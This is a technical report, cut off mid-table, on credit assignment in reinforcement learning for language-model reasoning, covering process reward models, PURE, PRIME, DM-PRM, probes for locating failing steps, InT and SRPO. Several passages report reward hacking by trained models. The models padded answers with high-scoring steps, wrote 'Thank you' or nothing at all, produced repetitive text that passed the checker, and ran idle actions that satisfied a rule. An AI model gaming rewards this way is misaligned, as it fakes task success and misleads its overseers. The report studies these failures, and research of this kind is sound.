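The wrong response earns 1.30, more than the 1 earned by a correct one-line answer. If the model writes step 2 twice and its chance of success stays at 0.60, the total rises to 1.90. The model can therefore earn more by padding its responses with steps that score well.

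The sum also assigns credit badly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step's credit is its own reward plus all later ones, which here gives 1.30, 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 and 0. Before any baseline is subtracted, step 1, which restates the problem, gets the most credit, and step 3 gets positive credit even though it drops a minus sign.

Rewarding the change in score removes the incentive to pad. Repeating step 2 earns no extra reward, because the score is 0.60 before and after the second copy. As with changes in value, the total reward is the last score minus the first, however many steps the response has.

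### Why score changes are safe, and what that costs

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide training. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A PRM's score can serve as the potential. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra reward for a step is the change in score.

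For a response with outcome reward $R$, the credit for the step taken from prefix $s_t$ is then

$$R + \big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] + \big[\Phi(s_{t+2})-\Phi(s_{t+1})\big] + \cdots = R - \Phi(s_t)$$

provided that every finished response has a potential of 0. This is the same credit that PPO's critic gives at λ = 1. A bad PRM therefore can't change the average update, but even a perfect one blames the two sound steps before the error almost as much as the error itself.

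The guarantee fails if the reward includes the PRM's score for the finished response, because that score then acts as a second outcome reward that the model can learn to exploit.

Setting λ = 0 credits each step with only its own change, which puts most of the blame on step 3. The result then depends on how accurately the PRM scores individual steps.

### Measuring progress with a different model

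Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its own progress, measured by how much it changes the chance of success of a separate model, the prover. Their process advantage verifiers (PAVs) are networks trained to predict this progress. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\mu$ is the prover, the multiplier for a step $a$ is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

$Q^\pi$ is the trained model's value after the step, but training uses the outcome reward in its place. $A^\mu$ is the change in the prover's value, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

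Using the trained model as its own prover would, on average, only rescale the update. $Q^\pi$ is the value before the step plus the step's advantage $A^\pi$, and that value drops out as a baseline. The multiplier is then effectively $(1+\alpha)A^\pi$, so the average update has the same direction as in training on outcomes alone. The step scores can still reduce noise, which is how VinePPO's rollouts help.

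A different prover changes the direction of the update, so the choice matters. For small updates and exact values, the paper derives a lower bound on the model's improvement that is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}A^\mu(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\Big]$$

The variance is large when the prover's progress differs between the steps the model might take. The other term is negative when the prover and the model tend to rank those steps in opposite orders. A useful prover therefore separates the steps clearly without ranking them too differently from the model.

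One way to build a prover is to give the trained model $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them succeeds. Its value is $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$. In the running example, the choice of $K$ determines which step gets the most blame:

| Prover | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0 | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0 | +0.04 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.34 |
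| Best of 32 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.97 |

With four attempts, step 3 still gets the largest penalty. With 32, the prover almost always finds the missing sign, so nearly all of the penalty falls on step 5, where the wrong answer becomes final. The largest penalty shifts from step 3 to step 5 between six and seven attempts.

Extra attempts help most on hard problems. If two steps lead to values of 0.01 and 0.02, their best-of-4 values are 0.039 and 0.078, a difference almost four times as large. But the formula transforms an estimate of the model's own value, so it also magnifies errors in that estimate.

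### Results with process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy task where values could be computed exactly. A small network had to write ten tokens containing a hidden sequence of five, and earned a reward only if the whole sequence appeared. Adding the prover's progress to the reward helped only when the prover was of intermediate strength. It then made learning about ten times as sample-efficient, and the network reached perfect accuracy within 350 iterations.

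They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 512 tokens. Accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, though the paper's abstract gives the gain as more than 6. Training also needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter model trained with PAVs solved some problems that its starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

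The saving in samples doesn't count those used to label the verifier's training data. One verifier's dataset has over 300,000 prefixes with 20 continuations each, or about 6 million in total. The whole reinforcement learning run for the 2B model used about 320,000 responses, at 32 per batch. Reusing the verifier over several training runs might save enough samples to make up for the labelling, but for a single run the labelling used far more samples than the training.

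The experiments also leave some doubt about how much the separate prover contributed. The best prover for both models was the 2B model before its final round of fine-tuning, so in the 2B run the prover and the trained model started out nearly alike. With two such similar models, the theory predicts that the prover changes the average update little, and part of the early gain may come from less noise. The models became less alike as training continued, because the prover stayed fixed while the trained model improved.

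Tests of search during problem-solving provide separate evidence for using provers of intermediate strength. The 2B model did better with a best-of-4 prover than with a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover, and the 27B model did better with the 9B model as prover than with itself.

Each step's score adds imprecise credit from the outcome to more precise credit from progress, which is multiplied by $\alpha$. With a best-of-4 prover, a perfect baseline and the $\alpha$ of 3 used for the 9B model, step 3, which contains the sign error, gets −0.60 from the outcome and −1.89 from progress. Step 2 gets −0.50 and +0.11, so this response still lowers its probability, though far less than step 3's. The paper shows that the combined score predicts final success from an unfinished response better than the model's value alone. It doesn't check whether the largest drop falls on an invalid step.

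Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's value instead of its progress. The model learned to start its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step like step 1 of the running example. A capable prover succeeds from there almost as often as from the original problem, so the step earns a high value despite making no progress. If training could compare every possible step, subtracting the prover's earlier value wouldn't change the update, so they attribute the failure to noise.

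### Letting the worst step decide

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep the raw scores but don't add them up. Their method, PURE, sets the value of a response to its lowest step score, because researchers often rank finished answers in this way. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the worst step, the credit is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\ldots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

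In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

It then adds up these weighted scores as usual. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the result approaches the minimum.

The PRM in this study learned from the human labels in PRM800K and gives negative scores to steps it considers wrong. Suppose it scores the running example as follows:

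| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | +0.9 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Credit from the sum | +0.1 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Credit from the minimum | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the minimum assigns equal blame to steps 1 to 3 and none to the steps after the error. The sum separates step 3 from its neighbours more clearly, but it also rewards the model for restating the problem, which encourages more such text. Adding high-scoring steps can't raise a minimum, so PURE improves on the sum by removing this incentive. It locates the error no better than the sum does.

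An example from the paper shows the same pattern. A wrong response begins with three steps that only plan the solution, and summing the scores gives them credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. With the weighted minimum at $T = 1$, every step gets a negative value. The fifth step, the first incorrect one, gets the largest penalty, −0.32, but the correct fourth step still gets −0.27. At $T = 0.1$, the setting used in training, the same scores would give each of the first five steps about −0.66, although only the fifth is wrong.

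The rule also assigns credit strangely in correct responses. If three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, their credits are 0.6, 0.6 and 0 before any baseline is subtracted, so the weakest step gets as much credit as the best one and the good step after it gets none.

### Accuracy with PURE

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. With summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum step score, training was stable for at least 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as outcome rewards in about 30% of the training steps.

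| Reward | AMC 2023 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5% | 39.5% |
| Outcomes only | 60.0% | 48.3% |
| PRM scores only | 60.0% | 48.3% |
| PRM scores, plus outcomes for a tenth of the problems | 82.5% | 53.3% |

The paper reports 49.3% for PRM scores alone, but its five individual scores average 48.3%, the same as for outcome rewards.

Combining the rewards raised the average score by 5 points over outcome rewards alone, but almost all of this gain comes from AMC 2023. That benchmark has only 40 problems, so its 22.5-point gain is nine problems. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 0.6 points. Two other starting models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, spread more evenly across the benchmarks, which is better evidence that the combination helps. The faster learning also required a PRM trained on human step labels, which outcome rewards don't need.

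### How models exploit step scores

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task it is supposed to measure. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), PURE's minimum suppresses it. Cheng and colleagues are more cautious. In the run they describe with PRM scores alone, hacking still began at training step 270, when PRM rewards rose while true accuracy fell sharply. They saw the same problem in every run without outcome rewards.

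They describe three forms of hacking:

- With summed scores, the model wrote plans and never solved the problem.
- With a baseline equal to the average reward per step, the model put the whole response into one very long step, because this baseline penalises responses with more steps.
- With the minimum, the model eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

The last form works because the PRM scores each sentence using only the text up to that point, so a harmless sentence can score well even if no solution follows. Tying the final score to the actual outcome removes this reward. If the start of a problem has a value of 0.50, a response with no solution ends at 0 and loses 0.50, regardless of its wording.

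Adding known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept the main run stable, but outcome rewards can also fail. In another run, with doubled PRM rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM didn't penalise the repetition because its training data contained no such text.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper of January 2025 lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates training.

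PURE partly addresses the objection about reward hacking, since a few known answers delayed or prevented hacking in the reported runs. It doesn't address the objection about labels, because its PRM depends on human labels.

### Token rewards from outcomes alone

PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, avoids both step boundaries and step labels. Cui and colleagues introduced it in 2025. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, alongside a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and defines the reward for token $y_t$ as

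$$r_t = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The sum of these rewards over a response is its score, and training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that correct responses score higher than wrong ones. PRIME updates this model throughout training using the outcomes of new responses, so the reward model can adapt as the main model changes.

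What the token rewards measure is easiest to see in an ideal case. Suppose $\pi_\phi$ has learned to write exactly what the reference model writes when it succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the rewards within a step then add up to

$$\beta\,\log\frac{V_{\text{ref}}(\text{after the step})}{V_{\text{ref}}(\text{before the step})}$$

where $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's chance of success. If this equals the values in the running example, step 1 gets 0, step 2 gets +0.18β, step 3 gets −1.79β and step 4 gets 0. Step 5 gets an unlimited penalty, because the chance of success falls from 0.10 to exactly 0 and the logarithm has no lower bound.

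A real model would give the wrong answer a small probability rather than zero. If that probability were a hundredth of the reference model's, step 5 would get −4.6β. PRIME would then penalize step 5, which states the wrong answer, more than step 3, which caused it. PRIME also adds all later token rewards to each token's own, which would give the five steps −6.2β, −6.2β, −6.4β, −4.6β and −4.6β. Step 3 then gets the largest penalty, but it is only slightly larger than the penalties for the two sound steps before it.

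Cheng and colleagues report that a model trained with PRIME from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 48.9% across their benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for their own model trained on outcomes alone. The two models had different training recipes, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of PRIME's token rewards. It also doesn't show which tokens those rewards penalize.

### Asking a general model about each step

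CAPO (credit assignment policy optimization, 2025) also avoids training a PRM. It uses an existing general language model to critique all steps of a response in one pass. CAPO combines several of these critiques by voting, then gives tokens in steps judged wrong less credit than the rest.

An accurate judge would flag step 3 of the running example, and possibly steps 4 and 5, which repeat its error. In the example about coloured tiles, it would flag the false product in step 1, even though the model corrects the product immediately and the error does no harm. Voting helps with random mistakes, but not with those the judge makes every time. Even the large judge compared in the previous section failed to identify the right step in many flawed responses.

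Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use a cheaper kind of judge. A decision model answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities and writes no text. Their method, DM-PRM, asks it whether each step made progress towards completing the task. If $p_k$ is the probability of "yes" for step $k$, the step's credit is

$$c_k = \frac{p_k-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

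where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group of responses. The method multiplies this credit by a weight and adds it to the usual group advantage. Each step gets only its own credit, and Fan and colleagues point out that this isn't potential-based shaping, so it can change what the model learns to do.

The question works less well for locating an error. Step 1 only restates the problem and makes no progress, so an accurate judge would answer "no" for it as well as for the step that drops the minus sign. If the probability is 0.9 for step 2 and 0.1 for the other four steps, and the rest of the group has the same mean and spread, step 2 gets +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. Adding GRPO's −1 with a weight of 1 gives +1 for step 2 and −1.5 for the rest. DM-PRM would therefore reward the promising approach but penalize the sign error no more than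 the harmless first step.

### Large gains on agent tasks

Fan and colleagues tested DM-PRM on agents, which act over many turns, so each turn is a natural step. In ALFWorld, the agent carries out household tasks in a text simulation. In WebShop, it has to buy a product that matches a description. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with groups of eight attempts:

| | ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
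|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |

Part of the advantage comes from tasks on which every attempt fails, as happened for 9 of 16 tasks in the first ALFWorld iteration. Outcome rewards provide almost no information about those attempts, but DM-PRM still separates useful actions from useless ones. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per ALFWorld run.

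But the decision model also adds knowledge that the training rewards don't contain. The ALFWorld question defines what counts as progress, such as opening a place the agent hasn't searched or picking up an object the task needs. The gain therefore comes from both better credit assignment and advice on how to do the task. On WebShop, most of the evaluation goals also occur in training. On goals kept out of training, the improvement was smaller but still substantial, from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run per method.

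Step credit can also make training worse. In one experiment, a simple rule replaced the decision model. It gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step, and 0 to all other actions. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 iterations, it succeeded in 11.4% of episodes in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM, again with one run each.

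On WebShop, even the decision model's scores gave the wrong incentive at first. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchase scores averaged 0.08 and search scores 0.46. The score for each failed purchase may well have been right, but comparing every step with the group's overall mean penalized buying in general. The agent learned to buy less, and the number of purchases in 128 episodes fell from 39 to 23 within three iterations. To fix this, Fan and colleagues compare purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

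### Checking the judge

The paper tests whether the decision model recognises useful actions in ALFWorld. On trajectories that mix expert and random actions, picking up an object named in the task scored 0.916 on average, while picking up another object scored 0.074. A first visit to a place scored 0.436 and a return visit 0.170. These differences are sensible, but the question describes most of them, and many failures in mathematics are less obvious than picking up the wrong object.

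The decision model's input also includes whether the episode succeeded, so it could give low scores to every step of a failed episode. This doesn't seem to happen in ALFWorld. The kind of action explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome 7%, and actions with no effect scored equally low in successful and failed episodes. This shows that the scores distinguish between kinds of action, but not that they identify the particular action that made an episode fail.

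Zhang recommends calibration against real continuations, which the paper doesn't report. It runs the decision model on *ProcessBench* and three other benchmarks for locating errors, but compares only its cost and speed with those of a language-model judge. Scoring 1,000 items cost $0.06 to $0.73 with the decision model and $10.70 to $27.20 with the judge. Without accuracy figures, there is no evidence yet that the decision model can find an error such as a dropped minus sign in a derivation.

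## Locating the failing step after a wrong answer

Training averages over many responses, so a method can improve a model without finding the step that made a particular answer wrong. Someone diagnosing a single wrong response needs to find that step, or to know that no such step exists. Researchers have looked for it in the model's internal activations and in its explanation of the mistake. In puzzles with fixed rules, a program can check every step.

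### How often there is a step to find

In October 2026, Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong responses by the recoverability rule described in the first section. They gave 35,854 hard mathematics problems to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and collected 144,000 responses from each model. The models answered 80% and 83% correctly, respectively. The researchers cut each wrong response into steps of at least 400 tokens. They ran 8 rollouts each from the problem alone, from steps 1 and 2, and from every second step after that, then retested some of these points with 16 rollouts.

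With the rule's threshold of 0.1, a single success in 8 rollouts makes a point recoverable, because 1/8 is 0.125. With 16 rollouts it takes two. The rule separates three types of failure:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start ("capability gap") | 56% | 53% |
| Recoverable at first, then lost at a PIT step | 39% | 38% |
| Recoverable at every tested point ("near miss") | 5% | 9% |

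Fewer than half of the wrong responses were therefore recoverable at the start. The shares varied by less than two percentage points across thresholds from 0.05 to 0.10, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Over 80% of the tested points had 8 rollouts, so their success rates were either 0 or at least 0.125, and any threshold in that range classifies them the same way.

The limit on rollout length may have inflated the top row. The original responses could use about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout stopped at 4,096. If the model normally needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, nearly all rollouts from the beginning will fail, and only points near the end of a sound solution will look recoverable. A response that goes wrong before reaching such a point then counts as unrecoverable from the start, even though the model might have solved the problem with more tokens.

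### Little value to lose

These shares are a problem for any method that looks for a drop in value. In a response that was unrecoverable from the start, no tested point has a success rate above 0.1, so even an obvious mistake can't cause a drop larger than 0.1. A near miss can contain large drops, but none of them makes the wrong answer inevitable, because the model could still have answered correctly from the last tested point.

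Even when a response has a PIT step, its success rate is often too low to fall far. In about a third of these responses, it never rose above 0.25. In the running example, the dropped minus sign lowers the success rate by 0.50. A larger drop is possible only if the success rate exceeds 0.50 somewhere in the response, which happened in only 18% of the wrong responses from the 4B model and 21% from the 8B model. The example is therefore unusually clear, at least for hard problems and 4,096-token rollouts.

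As in the tile example, the PIT step need not be the step with the largest drop. Subhnil and colleagues found that the best success rate still available just before the PIT step was usually low. In their tests, an older rule that picks the first step with the lowest estimated value chose the PIT step in only 15% of the 4B model's PIT responses and 13% of the 8B model's.

### Reading failure from hidden states

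A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small network that uses these numbers to predict something about the response, while the language model stays fixed. A trained probe needs no rollouts, so one that could find the PIT step would be very useful.

The study's main probe, the confidence probe, reads hidden states from two layers at one token per step. After each step it predicts whether the final answer will be correct. The training label for every step is the final outcome, so the probe is much like a critic for a frozen model.

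The researchers measured the probe's predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

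The researchers had decided before the test that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states. The lead was about 0.035. But adding the probe's score to the eleven text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states seem to contain a little information that those features miss, though a better text-based predictor might close the gap.

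The probe was also well calibrated, but it missed most failures. The table shows how many wrong responses of each type it rated as at least 50% likely to be correct:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at a PIT step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The cutoff explains part of this. About four in five responses are correct, so a calibrated probe needs strong evidence before it rates one below 50%. But the cutoff is the same for every type, and the probe was much better at detecting near misses. After adjusting for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best success rate at the start, PIT responses were still 12.5 percentage points more likely than near misses to go undetected at 8B. At 4B the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest.

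A plausible explanation is that the probe detects how settled the model is on its answer. A model that drops a minus sign and continues without rechecking the step may be as settled as one that made no mistake. In a near miss, other continuations still lead to other answers, and the hidden states may reflect that uncertainty. The study doesn't test this explanation.

A probe's ranking of failures depends partly on how it was trained, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. A second, combined probe reads the same hidden states, but on wrong responses it learns from the rollout success rates instead of the final outcome. At 8B, the confidence probe scores a randomly chosen PIT response above a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. The combined probe does so only 40% of the time, which reverses the order. Subhnil and colleagues suspect the training target is the cause, since near misses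 have higher success rates at the end by definition. But the probes also differ in other ways, including which steps they can see, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

The researchers also tried to separate the two types that the confidence probe misses equally often. They trained a classifier on transcoder activations, a much wider and sparser representation of part of the model's computation. For the 8B model, it distinguished problems labelled unrecoverable from problems labelled PIT with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline without hidden states. For the 4B model, the scores were 0.67 and 0.62, a difference just short of the required margin. Ordinary hidden states from the same layers did worse than the baseline for both models. The classifier needs a finished wrong response and does not identify where the response went wrong.

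### Probes against a rule based on length

To locate the PIT step, the researchers trained a pointer probe, which reads a whole finished response and chooses one step. They compared it with a rule that ignores the content of the response. For a response with $L$ steps, the rule always guesses

$$t = \text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

where the fraction $f$ is fitted on other problems. The rule does well because PIT steps tend to come late. The median was 70% of the way through the response at 4B and 75% at 8B.

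A guess counts as correct if it falls within two steps of the PIT step in either direction. This is generous, because each step has at least 400 tokens, so the five-step window covers at least 2,000.

| Probe | Within two steps | Length rule on the same responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Value probe trained on rollout rates, 4B | 34–36% | 48.1% |
| Largest drop in a probe trained on final outcomes, 4B | 30–34% | 48.1% |
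| Value probe trained on rollout rates, 8B | 40–43% | 50.3% |

The pointer probe didn't beat the rule in any of 10 runs. Averaging five pointer probes gave a lead over the rule of 2.6 points under one training setup, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0, and 1.7 points under another, with an interval that includes zero. The probe isn't simply copying the rule, since exactly one of the two was right in about a third of the responses, and in roughly half of those it was the probe. This is weak evidence that the probe has found something useful, because any two different guesses would produce some disagreement like this.

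The third row is the most relevant to the methods in this report. Its probe learns from final outcomes, as a critic does, and selects the step where its predicted value falls the most. This is similar to using a critic to search for an error, and it does much worse than guessing a fixed position late in the response.

The confidence probe's results show why such drops are hard to use. For the 8B model, the predicted chance of success was 3.5 percentage points lower at the PIT step than at the other steps of the response, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. For the 4B model, the comparison with steps in a similar position found no detectable difference. Such a small signal is consistent with the earlier finding that PPO's critics predict the direction of value changes no better than chance.

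### Searching with rollouts

Subhnil and colleagues also simulated a rollout search on 818 PIT responses from the 4B model, using stored success rates. The search narrows the interval containing the first unrecoverable point, much as OmegaPRM does for the first error. It came within two steps of the PIT step in 80.4% of cases and used the rates from only 6.6 points per response on average.

The search's 80.4% can't be fairly compared with the probes' much lower scores, because the search read the same success rates that defined the correct answer, so random errors in those rates couldn't lower its score. A fair test would run the search on fresh rollouts. The 80.4% mainly shows that the search can skip most of the tested points and usually still agree with the full scan. Even under these ideal conditions, it misses a fifth of the cases, probably because a point it skipped later in the response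 had a success.

### Errors in the labels

The PIT labels are noisy. Labels based on 16 rollouts agreed with a reference based on more rollouts 75% of the time, and labels based on 8 rollouts agreed 64% of the time. The 818 responses used for the search had even fewer rollouts, with 4 per point and 8 at some points. Of the 815 that were also in the main collection, 84 had a different failure type there, usually "unrecoverable from the start".

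The rule for recoverability can also assign a PIT step to a response whose value never changes. Suppose the value is 0.02 throughout and the researchers test 15 points with 8 rollouts each. There is a 91% chance that at least one of the 120 rollouts succeeds. A single success makes its point and every earlier point look recoverable. Unless the last success comes at the very end, the response gets a PIT step just after it, typically about three quarters of the way through. The retests with 16 rollouts would remove many of these false labels from the main collection, because one success in 16 no longer counts. Lucky successes could still partly explain why PIT steps tend to come late, and a rule that always guesses late would then predict the false labels fairly well.

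Subhnil and colleagues consider label noise the most important limit on their localization result. No one knows how high a perfect method would score against these labels. They also found that an error in storing the hidden states had placed each reading up to 512 tokens earlier than intended. For about half of the responses, the reading meant for the final step fell inside an earlier step. They didn't repeat the experiments with the correct positions. All the results come from one family of models on hard mathematics.

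Whether a step is the PIT step also depends on what the model writes afterwards, because a later recovery moves the PIT step. A probe that reads only the text so far may therefore be unable to identify it, even with better data. This limit doesn't explain the pointer probe's errors, because that probe reads the finished response.

### Does the model represent its own mistakes?

The study shows that a model's hidden states carry some information about whether its answer is right. It doesn't show that they also indicate when the reasoning fails, but it can't rule this out, because the probes may have been applied to the wrong tokens or trained on labels that were too noisy.

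Subhnil and colleagues summarise other work from 2025 and 2026, which has mixed results. Among the positive results, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes can predict whether an intermediate answer is correct, and *ReProbe* (2026) used probes to estimate the correctness of individual steps. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) located a first local error from the geometry of hidden states. These results don't contradict the failure to find PIT steps, because an invalid line can leave a trace in the hidden states even if the model later corrects it, whereas a PIT step may contain no false statement.

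Some of the signal may have little to do with reasoning. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) reports that, before a model writes any of its answer, a simple probe can separate the problems it will fail from those it will solve. Such a probe can only be responding to the problem. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that differences in format explained a probe's accuracy on another task.

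It is also unclear whether models use this information. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) decoded a correctness signal from every model it tested, but steering two of the models along the signal's direction didn't consistently make them more accurate. In a few cases in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an internal representation changed a model's output even though none of the tested decoders could read the answer from it, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

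### Asking the model to compare its work with a solution

A simpler approach is to show the model its wrong response and ask where it went wrong. *InT*, from January 2026, makes this easier by also giving the model a reference solution. The procedure has four stages:

1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes a response and gets the wrong answer.
2. The same model compares its response with the reference solution, checks each step, and names the first incorrect one.
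3. It writes a single replacement for that step, usually under 200 tokens. The researchers discard replacements that contain the final answer.
4. The model continues from the sound opening plus the replacement, without seeing the reference solution.

The researchers tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts:

| Where the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
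|---|---|---|
| The bare problem | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just before the named error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Just after the named error | 0.071% | 29 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

The paper emphasises the last row, where success is 22 times as likely as after the original error. The second and third rows are more informative about credit assignment. The chance of success was about as low before the named step as after it, so by the value-change definition the step did almost no damage. One would expect this from problems that are close to unrecoverable from the start.

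The gain comes from the content of the replacement. Most of the gain disappears without the reference solution, and even a replacement that doesn't state the answer can pass on the key idea. The tests measure whether continuations succeed, so they don't show how often the model names the right step. A useful control would insert equally informative text at a random step. The nearest comparison in the paper used 176 problems and gave the model part of the reference solution as a hint. The model solved 11 problems with the hint and the sound opening, 18 with the replacement, and 25 with both the hint and the replacement. This slightly favours a targeted correction, though the hint and the replacement differ in content.

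### Training on corrected steps

*InT* then trains the model to write these replacements unaided. The researchers started with about 4,500 hard problems and kept the 1,076 for which at least one of 32 continuations succeeded. They fine-tuned the model to reproduce the correct opening steps and the replacement, but not the continuation. They then ran ordinary GRPO for 400 steps.

In a test on 235 problems, the fine-tuned model solved 202 at least once when its training text left out the successful continuation, but only 111 when the text included it. The researchers suggest that copying whole solutions narrows what the model explores later.

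The paper reports an average score of 33.7 after the full procedure, compared with 28.3 for reinforcement learning alone. However, those averages include the reward on the training problems. Averaging only the four test benchmarks gives a smaller lead:

| Training | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) alone | 32.0 |
| RL with hints | 29.9 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then RL | 21.2 |
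| Fine-tuning on complete rewritten solutions, then RL | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuning on replacement steps, then RL | 34.9 |

Likewise, the headline gain of 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, is relative to the untrained model. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone provides almost 12 of those points.

The comparison with complete rewrites is the most informative control, because the model wrote both kinds of correction with the reference solution in view. Replacing one step worked 6 points better than rewriting the whole solution. The gain could come from correcting the right step, or from keeping the training text close to what the model would write anyway, since nearly all of the text around a replacement is the model's own. Of all the training texts the paper compared, those with replacement steps were the most probable under the original model, which supports the second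 explanation.

### Restarting where the model thinks it went wrong

Samanta and colleagues' method, self-reset policy optimization (SRPO), looks for the failing step without a reference solution. The model writes its reasoning as up to 20 separate thoughts. When a response fails, the model is told that the answer is wrong and asked for the number of the first thought it can't justify. It then writes four new continuations from just before that thought. SRPO applies group advantages only to the new text, alongside an ordinary GRPO update on four responses written from the beginning.

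This study includes a control that the previous one lacks, random-reset policy optimization (RRPO). RRPO is the same as the study's main method except that it restarts at a randomly chosen thought, so any difference in results must come from the choice of step.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to choose carefully. Call a point improvable if some next step would raise the expected reward by at least $\tau$, and let $p$ be the share of points the model visits that are improvable. The number of sampled continuations needed for a reliable update then grows as

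$$\frac{1}{\tau^2p^2}\ \text{ with random restarts}, \qquad \frac{1}{\tau^2}\ \text{ with an oracle that finds improvable points}$$

If a tenth of the points are improvable, the oracle reduces the number by a factor of 100, but this result assumes the oracle never makes a mistake.

The model's diagnoses are far from that standard. On programming problems, a trained 7-billion-parameter model named a step at or before the one Claude Opus 4.5 chose in about half of the cases. In the other half it restarted too late, with the error already in the text. This criterion is also lenient, because a model that always named step 1 would meet it every time. The trained model instead concentrated its choices in the early middle of the response, but the paper doesn't report how often a random choice would have met the criterion.

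The programming experiment gives the clearest evidence that the diagnosis helps. SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast as GRPO and ended with a higher one, while random restarts did no better than GRPO. The training and test sets contained the same 383 problems with different unit tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain carries over to new problems. In the first update, 88% of the restarted groups provided no gradient because all outcomes within each group were identical. By the last of the 11 updates, this had fallen to 66%.

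The broader benchmarks are more puzzling. Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven for Qwen2.5-14B and six for OLMo-3-7B. Some of the results for the Qwen model, averaged over three runs, were:

| | Untrained | GRPO | Random restart | Self-diagnosed restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
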